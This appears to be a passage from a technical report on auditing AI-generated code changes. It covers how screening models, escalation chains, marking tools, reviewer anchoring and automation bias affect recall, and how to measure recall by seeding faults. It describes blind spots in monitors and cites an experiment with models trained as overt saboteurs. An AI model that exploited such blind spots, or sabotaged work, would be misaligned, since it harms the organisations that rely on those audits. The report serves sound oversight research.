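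Radiologists in MASAI's AI group also used the model to help detect cancers, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of choosing who gets a second reader. For code, the closest equivalent would be a trusted model that chooses between one auditor and two for changes already in the queue. Using the model to choose between one auditor and none is riskier, and MASAI did not test it.

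### Tiered triage of security alerts

Security teams let their first stage close cases, and that stage's recall varies widely. Kersten and colleagues asked ten new tier 1 analysts at a commercial security centre to sort real alerts mixed with alerts from simulated attacks. Five worked as usual. The other five followed a written four-stage process: checking whether the alert is relevant, looking for related alerts, examining the affected machine, and looking for evidence that an attack had succeeded.

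The analysts working as usual recognised 29 of the 44 alerts worth escalating (66%), and those using the process recognised 39 (89%). Each group wrongly escalated 3 of the 56 other alerts, so the second group did not do better merely by escalating more freely. If a specialist with a recall of 0.9 then reviewed the escalated alerts, the combined recall would be 0.59 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. Improving the first stage can therefore raise combined recall more than hiring a better specialist.

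The experiment was small, and Kersten and colleagues did not assign the analysts at random. The first five recruits got the process and additional training, and the next five did not. The tier 2 analyst who helped write the process also set the correct answers, which may have favoured people who followed it. Recall also varied widely between individuals, from 38% to 89% among the analysts without the process.

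AI models have had trouble with the same job. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, to AI agents that could search the network's records. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When a search returned no records, the agent often took this as a reason to close the alert, although it might have run the wrong search. A code reviewer makes a similar mistake by clearing a change after one test shows no failure.

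Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision and a second challenges it from a separate context. A third agent judges between them and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. But the test was easier than it sounds, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Flagging every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

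In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), using an AI model to screen security alerts reduced reviewers' work but nearly halved the number of attacks contained. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 of 73 attacks, with 76 reviews a day. With screening, the model acted alone on alerts it confidently judged malicious, closed those it judged benign, and sent people only the rest. This reduced the work to 6 reviews a day and the median time to contain an attack from 28.7 to 8.9 minutes. But the team contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model had closed alerts about some of the others.

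A live system at Sophos, a security company, appears to do much better. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, trained a model on analysts' past decisions and let it close alerts that analysts would probably not investigate. Over six months it handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, the company sent analysts a sample of the alerts the model would have closed, taking an equal proportion from each category.

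The company's own staff reported this figure, and it measures disagreement with analysts. If the analysts also overlooked an attack, the model's mistake would count as a correct decision, so the figure again relies on the perfect-auditor assumption. Security teams also get more than one chance to catch an attack, whereas a flawed code change usually passes through the queue once. Turcotte and colleagues found that in all but two cases, the security event behind a wrongly closed alert produced other alerts that the model handled correctly.

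### How the first reviewer's notes can mislead the specialist

People who see somebody else's judgement first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A specialist who reads "possible SQL injection in line 40" may examine line 40, find it harmless and release the change, missing the serious fault in line 90. In the 2021 code-review experiment, eight reviewers mistook an ordinary programming error for the vulnerability, and a note from any of them would have pointed a specialist to the wrong place.

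A general reviewer who flags freely will write many such notes. Suppose the reviewer sees the real fault in 71% of flawed changes and flags 30% of the other flawed changes because something harmless looks odd, as happens with sound changes. Together, these flags cover about 80% of flawed changes, which gives the recall of 0.8. A specialist who reviews the flagged changes afresh finds 90% of their faults regardless of the note, so combined recall is 0.72. A specialist who checks only the place in the note misses the fault in every change flagged for the wrong reason, and combined recall drops to 0.64.

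We don't know how strongly notes affect specialists who audit code, but AI agents show a similar effect. In two of the approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested, an agent reviewed its own decision while still seeing all its earlier reasoning. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In their new system, the agent that judged between proposal and challenge corrected 31 wrong decisions and made no right ones wrong. People may not react as language models do, but the comparison supports keeping a second opinion separate from the reasoning behind the first.

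Withholding the notes altogether would make the specialist spend time rediscovering what the general reviewer may already have found, such as which other files a change affects. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI-supplied guidance on an alert's relevant features raised security analysts' accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% when they received it once. A version given over several rounds brought no overall gain. The analysts saw the successful version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

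As a reasonable compromise, the specialist can record a provisional verdict before opening the notes, as an independent auditor would. The notes should report observations, such as which inputs the reviewer tried and what happened, and omit reassurances about the parts that seemed fine. This adds a little time to a review that already takes three hours. The same tendency affects people who work with software that highlights suspicious lines.

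### When the specialist is no better than the general reviewer

A final review is worthwhile only if the specialist can tell real faults from false alarms better than the previous reviewer. If both have a recall of 0.8, the specialist wrongly releases one in five of the flawed changes they receive, and the chain's combined recall is 0.64. In that case it may be better to treat the two as equal reviewers and let either one stop a change.

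This can happen even when the specialist is better on average, because the cases that reach the top are often unusually hard. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on cases where the AI judges declined to give a verdict, compared with 90.2% on the cases the judges decided. A specialist with a recall of 0.9 on a typical set of faults may therefore have a lower recall when receiving mainly cases that left others unsure. Some of these cases are hard because the question has no clear answer, and greater expertise can't settle them.

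The specialist may also have the wrong expertise. A general reviewer who knows the payroll rules could correctly flag the change that lets employees buy a negative number of vacation days, and an expert in database attacks could then release it. In Chromium OS, familiarity with a file helped reviewers catch defects, but a long record of reviews across the project did not. An organisation should choose a specialist whose expertise matches the suspected fault, and perhaps require the specialist, before releasing the change, to show why that fault can't occur.

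### Waiting for the specialist

Specialists are scarce, so an organisation will want to keep them busy. But a specialist who is nearly always busy has a long queue. In the simplest model, with one specialist, cases that arrive at random and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review begins is

waiting time = *u* / (1 − *u*) service times

Here *u* is the share of the specialist's capacity in use, and a service time is the average length of one review. In the invented case, the specialist has 192 hours of work and 200 hours available before the next 200 changes arrive, so *u* is 0.96.

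| Capacity in use | Wait in service times | Wait with three-hour reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 12 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 27 hours |
| 96% | 24 | 72 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 297 hours |

When 96% of specialists' available hours are in use, a change waits an average of 72 working hours, or nine eight-hour days, for a three-hour review. Increasing the available hours by a fifth, from 200 to 240, lowers use to 80% and the average wait to 12 hours. Sharing one queue between specialists also shortens the wait. With two specialists at 96% use, a change would wait about 12 times the length of a review instead of 24 times.

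A specialist who works this close to capacity can be overloaded by a small shift at an earlier stage. If the general reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 0.30 to 0.32, the specialist would receive about four more code changes and need 204 hours in total. The queue would grow for as long as the rate stayed that high.

False alarms may also slow each review. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test in which 51 participants, mostly students, sorted security alerts. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86% were. The 86% group took an average of 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 for the 50% group. The groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they recognised.

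In the second group, only a third of the alerts that the typical participant escalated were real attacks, compared with 80% in the first. The second group may not have judged worse, because it saw far fewer real attacks and both groups were right about three quarters of the time. The slowdown is more worrying for a specialist. In the invented case, 90% of the changes that reach a specialist are false alarms, and if reviews took 5% longer than three hours, the work would exceed the 200 hours available.

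The delay's effect on safety depends on whether the organisation merges changes before the specialist has decided on them. If it holds them back, a long queue slows development but lets no faults through. If it merges them first, a flawed change can run for nine days before anyone examines it properly. When changes are held back, however, developers will press for quick approvals, and the general reviewer may start to clear doubtful changes to spare the specialist. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the queue would almost disappear, but the chain's recall would fall to 0.54.

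## Tools that mark suspicious code for the auditor

An organisation that can't afford more reviewers may try to make its existing ones more effective with a marking tool, an AI tool that marks lines of code as suspicious for the auditor to check. The tool costs little to run, and it partly substitutes for a second reader when it marks a fault that the auditor would have overlooked. But people search differently with such a tool, and they can miss faults that they would have found without it.

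### Ways to present a tool's findings

The simplest tools highlight places without comment, as does software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied a tool that put its marks on low-resolution copies of the images, partly to discourage readers from relying on it for a diagnosis. Readers had to examine each marked spot on the original and judge it themselves.

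A written critique adds comments to suspicious lines explaining what might be wrong. This can help an auditor who reads the right line without recognising the fault. But a mistaken comment can be persuasive, and the auditor has to read and check every comment.

A tool can also supply evidence without a verdict. For the vacation program, it might show what happens to employees' pay when they enter a negative number of days, and leave the auditor to decide whether this matters. Security analysts in the ContextBuddy experiment received guidance that was partly of this kind.

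The organisation also has to decide whether auditors see the tool's output from the start or only after they have searched the code and recorded a verdict.

### How many faults the tool has to mark

Let *m* be the share of flawed changes in which the tool marks the fault, *a* the auditor's recall on those changes, and *b* the auditor's recall on the other flawed changes. If the auditor has the marks from the start,

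recall = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Strigini and colleagues use the same equation, written in terms of misses. Suppose the auditor catches 90% of marked faults (*a* = 0.9) and 30% of unmarked ones (*b* = 0.3), and has a recall of 0.6 without the tool. A tool that marks 60% of the faults raises recall to 0.66, which closes only 15% of the gap to perfect recall. A tool that marks half of them leaves recall unchanged, and one that marks fewer lowers it.

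If the auditor searches first and then checks the marks, the tool can only add to what the auditor has already found. With *r* as the recall of the auditor's own search,

recall = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *m* × *a*

The same tool then gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82, which closes 54% of the gap between 0.6 and 1. This assumes that the tool is as likely to mark a fault the auditor missed as any other fault.

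| Share of faults marked | Recall, marks from the start | Recall, own search first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Even a tool that marks every fault leaves recall below 1, because the auditor still has to judge the marked lines correctly.

The difference between *a* and *b* measures how closely the auditor's results follow the tool's but, as Strigini and colleagues point out, it does not show that the tool influenced the auditor. Suppose a tool marks all the easy faults in the invented queue and none of the hard ones, and the auditor ignores it. Recall is still 0.9 on the marked faults and 0.3 on the unmarked ones, as in the example, even though the tool had no effect. To measure the tool's effect, an organisation needs to know how often auditors find the same faults without it.

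Averages can also hide where a tool matters most. For a particular fault *i*, let *n*(*i*) be the probability that the tool fails to mark it, and let *t*(*i*) be the recall the auditor loses when the mark is missing. If E[*a*] is the average recall when every fault has a mark, then

average recall = E[*a*] − E[*n*] × E[*t*] − Cov(*n*, *t*)

The covariance is positive when the tool tends to miss the faults that the auditor most needs help finding, and recall is then lower than a calculation from the averages would give.

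Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult. The tool fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. A missing mark lowers the reader's recall by 4 percentage points on an easy cancer and by 50 points on a difficult one. Making the tool's misses on easy cancers ten times rarer lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

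### How AI reviews affected professional developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested written critiques with 29 participants, 28 of them working developers. The researchers put 48 issues into six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. About 70% of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

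The participants completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition they had no AI review. In another they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the third they started from a review that covered every injected issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told participants it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
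|---|---|---|---|
| Injected issues already in the supplied review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Injected issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

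Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, but they found no more of the injected issues than reviewers working alone. They would have found about 71% of the injected issues if they had searched as usual and if ChatGPT's misses had been independent of theirs.

The shortfall may have arisen because ChatGPT found mainly issues that people would have found anyway, or because its review made people search less. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, because participants with an AI review mostly commented on the places it had pointed out. The experiment can't settle which is right, since the paper does not report how often unaided reviewers found the issues that ChatGPT missed.

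In terms of the marking formula, *m* was 0.42 and *a* was probably about 0.9 or higher, so *b* must have been about 0.2 or lower. (This is a rough estimate, because it combines an average with a median.)

People who received the complete review kept nearly all of its comments, so they reported the injected issues. On average, they also added between five and six issues of their own, about as many as unaided reviewers reported beyond the injected ones. But every comment in the complete review was correct, so the result doesn't show how well people would have rejected wrong ones.

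Neither kind of AI review saved time. Reviews with AI support took longer on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reading and checking the comments used up whatever time participants saved on searching. Participants were about equally confident in all three conditions, so an auditor's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a tool has helped.

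ChatGPT mostly added minor points. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the injected issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the additional issues from ChatGPT. ChatGPT missed a serious error in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

The experiment was small. ChatGPT's review had an estimated effect of almost zero on the odds of finding an injected issue, but the results are compatible with anything from about half the odds to about double. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which would probably mark more of the serious faults. The finding most likely to remain relevant is that people concentrated on the places the tool had marked.

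That tendency matters even more when several auditors use the same tool. If all faults are equally hard without a tool and each auditor has a recall of 0.6, two independent auditors find 84% of the faults under the any-flag rule. Suppose a tool then marks half the faults for both auditors, and each has a recall of 0.9 on marked faults (*a*) and 0.3 on unmarked ones (*b*). Each auditor's overall recall is still 0.6, but the pair's falls to 0.75 because both now tend to miss the same unmarked faults.

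### When marks are missing or in the wrong place

The mammogram experiments separately measured what happens when a tool fails. They grew out of a British trial in which 50 film readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without a tool called R2 ImageChecker. On average, the tool did not significantly change how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they cleared.

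The trial included few cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*) assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. Twenty readers examined the cases with the tool's output, and they did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

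| Cancers | Found with the tool | Found without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The cases were hard, and experienced readers who looked at them again judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers with the tool still found fewer of the cancers (61%) than readers without it (73%). For cancers with no marks, the figures were 33% and 54%.

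The tool may not account for the whole difference, because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the tool also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. Its readers wrongly recalled 10% of healthy women, compared with 14% in the other group, so they may have demanded stronger evidence. Under the signal detection model, a threshold that much stricter would lower recall from 68% to about 61%, which is nearly half of the drop to 52%. The tool may have made readers stricter, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

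The readers also had reason to expect better marks, because they had all taken part in the earlier trial, where the tool marked most cancers. Nobody told them that it would miss two thirds of the new ones. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the same proportion as before. Similarly, if an AI system began to make a new kind of fault, the marks on its code could become less reliable, and the auditors might not notice.

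### Which readers the marks helped and hindered

An average effect near zero can hide benefits for some people and harm to others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked for such differences in the data from the British trial. Using only the readings made without the tool, they ranked readers by recall minus false-alarm rate and called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it.

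With the tool, the 44 lower-ranked readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or less than one extra cancer each. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it, so each missed about two more. The confidence interval for that loss is wide, from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the results. The six best readers may also have ranked so high partly by luck in the readings without the tool, in which case they would have done somewhat worse the next time anyway. The researchers doubt that luck explains much of the loss, because a reader's rank was not significantly related to recall. But the group had only six readers, so it is best to treat the loss as a warning.

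If the pattern holds for code, marks would do the most harm to the specialists an organisation relies on to find its hardest faults. A general reviewer might benefit from the marks, but a specialist should perhaps examine the code before seeing them, a precaution that also makes sense for a general reviewer's notes.

The tool also missed most of the cancers that people found difficult. It marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones (27%), or 68% overall. Most of the cancers that readers miss are difficult, however, so the tool would have marked only about 43% of the cancers missed by one of the 44 lower-ranked readers. This estimate assumes that, within each group of cancers, the tool's misses are unrelated to the reader's.

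### Why people miss what the tool doesn't mark

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or lack of output, instead of searching for oneself. Researchers introduced the term in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews this work and later experiments with students. Many of the students followed an automated aid when their other instruments contradicted it, even though they knew that the aid sometimes failed and the instruments never did.

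Automation bias can lead an auditor to flag a sound change because the tool marked it by mistake, or to clear a flawed change because the tool didn't mark it. Alberdi and colleagues consider complacency too simple an explanation for the second error, though it is a common one. In their research, a tool could affect people reading mammograms even when they said they distrusted it.

One possible cause is that people stop searching too soon. False marks can contribute, because every mark takes time to check. In an earlier evaluation, R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks on each case, while fewer than 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer. If a tool placed two marks on each of the 200 changes in the invented queue and an auditor spent three minutes on each mark, checking them would take 20 of the 200 hours available. People may also dismiss a correct mark after seeing many false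 ones.

People may also see a suspicious feature but dismiss it because the tool has not marked it. A mammogram reader who would normally call a woman back because of a doubtful spot may decide that an unmarked one is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) thought that some readers had done this, although the designers meant the tool only to help readers find suspicious spots. Telling readers to look more carefully would not prevent this error, because they have already seen the spot.

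Relying on an absence of marks can be reasonable. Suppose a tool leaves 5% of flawed changes and 30% of sound ones unmarked. In the invented queue, about 58 changes would then be unmarked, and on average only 0.4 of them would be flawed. That is about 0.7%, compared with 4% in the whole queue, so an auditor who is short of time would be right to spend less of it on these changes. But the tool has already missed any flaw in them, so the auditor is the last protection against it.

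### Searching before looking at the marks

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see an automated review only after finishing their own. They did not test this order, but their results and the mammography studies support it. The organisation should enforce the order by withholding the tool's output until the auditor records a verdict. In the British trial, the researchers told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but a reader who has both at hand can easily look at the marks first.

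Auditors may still not search the code fully under this arrangement. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that a more complicated procedure can increase time pressure. Auditors may also clear doubtful code on their first reading because they expect the tool to catch any faults they miss. In the invented example, if this lowered the recall of the first search from 0.6 to 0.4, recall after checking the marks would fall from 0.82 to 0.72. That is still higher than the first search's original recall of 0.6. The calculation again assumes that the tool's misses are independent of the auditor's.

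In the invented case, half the faults are easy to find and half are hard. The auditor finds 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, so seven in eight of the missed faults are hard. Each tool in the table marks 60% of all faults. When a tool marks a fault that the auditor had missed, the auditor then judges it correctly 90% of the time.

| Faults the tool marks | Share of the auditor's misses that it marks | Recall after checking the marks |
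|---|---|---|
| 90% of easy ones, 30% of hard ones | 38% | 0.74 |
| 60% of each | 60% | 0.82 |
| 30% of easy ones, 90% of hard ones | 83% | 0.90 |

The same faults are easy to detect for the tool in the first row and for the auditor, and R2 ImageChecker was closer to this pattern than to the others. An organisation that chooses a tool by overall detection rate would rate all three equally, although the third closes more than twice as much of the gap as the first.

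Using the same trusted model to select changes for audit and to mark the code makes the problem worse. Suppose the model sends eight flawed changes to audit, six because it recognises the real fault and two because something harmless looks odd. Its marks will be right in the first six, so *m* is 0.75, which looks good. In the other two, they will point to the harmless lines. The auditor can then easily conclude that these lines explain the high suspicion score, find nothing wrong with them and clear the change.

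In such a case, the high score and the marks come from the same mistaken judgement, even though they seem to support each other. A different model that marked 60% of faults, independently of the first, would on average mark the real fault in 1.2 of those two changes. It would mark only about 4.8 of the eight faults overall, so it might look worse than the first model, but it could correct some of the first model's mistakes. Showing both models' marks would cover about 7.2 of the eight faults.

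Marks also cause false alarms. Suppose the auditor first flags 10% of the sound changes, then flags 5% of the rest because of mistaken marks. The false-alarm rate rises to about 0.15, and the audit stops 28 sound changes instead of 19. An auditor without a tool who had the same false-alarm rate would have a recall of about 0.66. The auditor could therefore have gained about 6 of the tool's apparent 22-percentage-point improvement in recall by lowering the threshold for flagging changes.

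### From AI critics to AI code reviewers

The case for written critiques rests partly on an OpenAI study. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out errors in AI-written answers, mainly code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. They then compared the model's critiques with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience.

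CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They do not claim that CriticGPT would have beaten the best human reviewers.

The study also tested contractors working with the model. They received its comments already filled in and could keep, change, delete or add to them. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. Their main contribution was apparently to remove false alarms, much like the specialist at the end of an escalation chain.

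This result may differ from that of Tufano and colleagues largely because the critiques differed in quality. A critic that finds more faults than its user can raise the user's recall even if the user does little searching alone. In the later experiment, ChatGPT's reviews covered only 42% of the injected issues, fewer than a typical participant found without help.

At least one code-review product started out below CriticGPT's level. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested an early version of the tool on seven collections of code with known vulnerabilities. It produced fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or minor style issues. In one collection, it examined 1,011 files and commented only on a typo.

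In this test the tool's *m* was close to zero. If auditors took the absence of comments as reassurance, their recall would be close to *b*, so they would do better without the tool. The test was harsh, because the researchers submitted whole programs at once instead of the small changes that reviewers usually see. They also used a preview version from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

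Two of the failures suggest precautions that would still make sense. The tool skipped some types of file, including one that sets the permissions of a mobile app, so a lack of comments could mean that it had not examined the code. An auditor should be able to see which files a tool has skipped. The tool also gave inconsistent results. It made no comments on one program the first time, but seven when the researchers asked it to review the code again. Repeating a review could therefore reveal more faults, but the auditor would have more comments to check.

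AI reviewers have since done much better in some tests. The three that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 caught between 85% and 91% of planted faults, more than most developers found in the experiments on human review. If *m* is 0.88, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, an auditor who sees the marks from the start has a recall of 0.83. Blocking every marked change without a human check would raise recall to 0.88, but it would also block every sound change that the tool marked by mistake.

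An auditor who searches first and then checks the same marks would reach a recall of 0.92 if the auditor and the tool missed faults independently. With a strong tool, the auditor's own search mainly helps by finding faults that the tool misses. These could be few and unusually hard, like the 28 faults that all three of Yang's reviewers missed. An auditor with a recall of 0.6 on ordinary faults might therefore find hardly any of them.

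A person can also find problems that a tool's conclusion misses by examining the details behind it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which the auditor judged whole AI models instead of code changes. Researchers had trained three of the five models to do harmful things openly. An automated agent tested each model, scored the individual conversations and wrote a summary. The summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three harmful models. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

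The agent had noticed the harmful behaviour of the other two models in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The experiment involved only one auditor and five models, and the harmful ones had no training in hiding what they did. Still, a tool for code auditors could lose evidence in the same way if it gave them only an overall score or a short summary of a long change. The tool would be safer if it showed the most suspicious lines separately, with the reason for each mark, and let the auditor open them after completing an independent search.

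## How to measure the miss rate of a real audit team

An organisation can measure its auditors' recall, instead of assuming they are perfect, by seeding the audit queue with known faults among ordinary changes and counting how many the auditors find. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) recount in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*.

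### The steps of a seeded-fault test

The organisation first has to choose the faults. Good candidates are serious faults that got past an earlier audit and were discovered later. Mistakes that the AI system made in other projects are also useful, because it may repeat them. A specialist should confirm that each fault is serious and that an auditor could find it with the code and tools available. Someone should also sort the faults into types, such as poor input checking or poor access control, before the test begins. Sorting them afterwards into "easy" and "hard" according to who found them would make the results for each type meaningless.

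The next step is to mix the faults into ordinary work at a realistic rate. The invented queue has 200 changes, of which 8 are seriously flawed. Adding 6 seeded changes raises the flawed share from 4% to about 7%, and ten such queues provide 60 seeded faults. Auditing the seeded changes adds 60 hours to the usual 2,000, plus the time to prepare them. A test in which half the changes were flawed would finish much sooner but probably overstate recall, because people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are common.

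Testers can add seeded changes before or after the trusted model selects what to audit. Adding them straight to the audit queue measures the auditors' recall, *r*. If testers add them before selection, the share caught is *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share the model selects, and the auditors receive whatever mix of faults the model passes on. This second method needs more seeded faults, because some never reach an auditor, but it tests selection and auditing together.

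Auditors may know that the organisation seeds faults, but they must not know where. A seeded change therefore has to match its neighbours in style, length, description and recorded author. Whoever prepares it should not audit the queue it goes into. After the test, the organisation can ask auditors to guess which changes it seeded. If they do better than chance on the changes whose faults they missed, something other than the fault revealed that those changes were seeded.

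A seeded fault should count as found only if the auditor points to it. An auditor who flags the change because of a harmless line has stopped it by luck, and might approve it once the author rewrites that line.

The team can estimate its false-alarm rate from the ordinary changes, because somebody has to investigate each flag anyway and can record whether it was justified. In the invented queue, about 19 of the 200 ordinary changes are falsely flagged, a rate of 9.6%. This is close to the true 10% because nearly all the changes are sound. The estimate will be too high if investigators dismiss real faults.

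Finally, the organisation has to remove every seeded fault before release. The dangerous ones are those auditors miss, so removing them can't depend on the audit. Someone outside the audit team should keep a list of seeded changes, and the system that merges code should reject everything on the list, whatever the auditor decided. If the test uses altered copies of real changes, the originals still need their own audit.

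### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have a close equivalent called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

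In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of cabin baggage screening results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. To check whether the scores reflected the ability to detect real items, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

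Screeners who found more projected items also found more real ones. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

However, the scores overestimated real detection. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected items should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. They consider the scores useful for comparing screeners and tracking performance over time. A code audit also needs an estimate of actual recall, because a safety claim depends on it.

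One reason for the difference may be that some projected items look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. A fault that a person seeds in AI-written code could look just as out of place.

The difficulty of the item mattered more than the screener's score. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, a screener with an average score would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest covert tests and 35% of the most complex ones. A screener one standard deviation better would find it in 87% of the simplest tests. These percentages are calculated from the model's coefficients and apply to one checkpoint and one type of machine. The odds of detecting a knife were about half those of detecting a gun.

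The airport data could not show how often screeners stopped harmless bags by mistake. The system counted all rejected bags together, including many that broke rules on liquids or electronics. Some screeners may therefore have scored well partly by flagging more bags. Systems that project pictures of whole bags can include harmless ones and measure false alarms directly.

Scoring individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. When the test was hard enough, about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score can have consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images.

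Screeners get through that many in months, but code auditors can't. If 3% of changes contain a seeded fault and each change takes an hour to review, an auditor needs more than 3,300 hours to encounter 100 seeded faults. Fewer faults might be enough for code if auditors differ more from each other than screeners do. Even so, most organisations will only be able to measure the team as a whole. They also have to collect every result. The US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) found that some airports had not sent their projection results to the national database, which made the data less useful for improving training.

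### How many seeded faults a claim needs

Suppose the auditors find every seeded fault. This doesn't show that they never miss one. If their true miss rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications. If a team misses none of 20 seeded faults, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 14%. With 60 faults the bound is 4.9%, so an organisation needs about 60 faults and no misses to claim a miss rate under 5%, and about 300 faults and no misses to claim one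 under 1%.

A single miss in 60 faults raises the upper bound to 7.7%, and the team would need to miss only one in 93 to get back under 5%. Even a team with a true recall of 0.99 has a 45% chance of missing at least one fault in 60 and so failing the test.

A single auditor is unlikely to get a perfect score. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that found that inspections catch 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average. If auditors find all 60 seeded faults, the organisation should check whether the faults were too easy or too recognisable.

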